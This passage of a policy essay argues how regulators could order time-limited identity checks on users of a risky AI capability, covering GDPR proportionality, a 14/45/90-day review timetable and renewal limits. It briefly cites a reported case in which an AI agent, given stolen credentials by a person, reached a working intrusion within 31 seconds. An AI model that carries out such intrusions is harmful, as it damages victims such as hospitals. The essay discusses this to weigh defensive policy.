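If the company acts alone, the Charter test normally does not apply, but the GDPR still does. Podda and colleagues note that the GDPR allows the use of personal data only if the purpose could not "reasonably" be achieved by other means. A developer that could solve the problem by checking 200 flagged accounts would therefore struggle to justify collecting 10,000 passports. No independent person or body would have to approve the check or decide when it should end, so the developer should publish its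 reasons and an expiry date.

### When waiting may be too late

The hardest objection is that patients could die while the regulator gathers evidence. Police may need weeks to recover session logs, and the developer needs time to match them to accounts. An attack can move much faster. In a case investigated by the security firm Sysdig, an AI agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. Roey Eliyahu, who runs another security firm, said defenders now had seconds instead of hours between the first warning and serious damage. No regulator can order a check that quickly, so a check would help only if it were already in place.

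This is a good argument for acting on incomplete evidence, but on its own it sets no limit on the measures it can justify. A regulator could use it to demand passports from all five million users, or to keep the check indefinitely, because nobody can prove that an attack will never come. It applies equally to any other capability that might cause sudden and serious harm.

A regulator that adopts the check to avoid the worst outcome of doing nothing should also consider the worst outcome of the check itself. A hospital's security team might fail it during an attack and lose access, and criminals might steal the stored documents. Other precautions may also work better. In the Sysdig case, a person chose the victim and supplied the first stolen credentials, and the agent used a known software flaw that the victim could have fixed.

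A short first period with an early review partly answers both arguments. Suppose the suspected threat has a 20% chance of being real. If the regulator orders ninety days at once, it imposes an average of 72 days of unnecessary checking (80% of 90). If it orders 14 days and a reviewer then ends the checks whenever the threat is not real, the average falls to about 11 days. Hospitals get the same protection for the first 14 days in both cases.

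Real reviewers will make mistakes, and two weeks may be too short to learn the truth. The first period also does some harm that ending the check early cannot undo, because users have already handed over their documents. It is therefore safer for the developer to begin with the narrowest version it can build and to delete the images immediately.

### Rules for starting, ending and renewing the check

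The order could use the following timetable. The exact days are a matter of judgement, but each decision needs its own evidence.

| Time | Decision | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Start the check for 14 days | A specific capability, a plausible way for it to cause serious harm to identifiable targets, and a reason why milder measures cannot protect them immediately |
| By day 14 | Allow the check to continue until day 90 | Records linking real attacks to the capability, and a test showing that milder measures would miss too many attackers |
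| Day 45 | Keep, narrow or end the check | Progress on safeguards, misuse since the start, figures on people turned away, and the abilities of open-weight models |
| Day 90 | End the check automatically | No evidence required |

An independent court or authority should make the decision due by day 14. If it has not decided by then, the check should lapse, so that delay never benefits the regulator. If a comparable open-weight model is released, a review should follow within a week, even if the next scheduled review is not due until day 45.

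The regulator should not be able to avoid the stricter test by issuing one 14-day order after another. A second order for the same capability would need evidence that was not available for the first. After day 90, the regulator could start a new check only if recent evidence would justify one even if there had been no earlier check. It would also have to explain what the developer had done during the first ninety days and why that was not enough. If the developer had made no serious effort to repair its safeguards, the regulator should order the repairs or switch the capability off before asking the same 10,000 people for their passports again.
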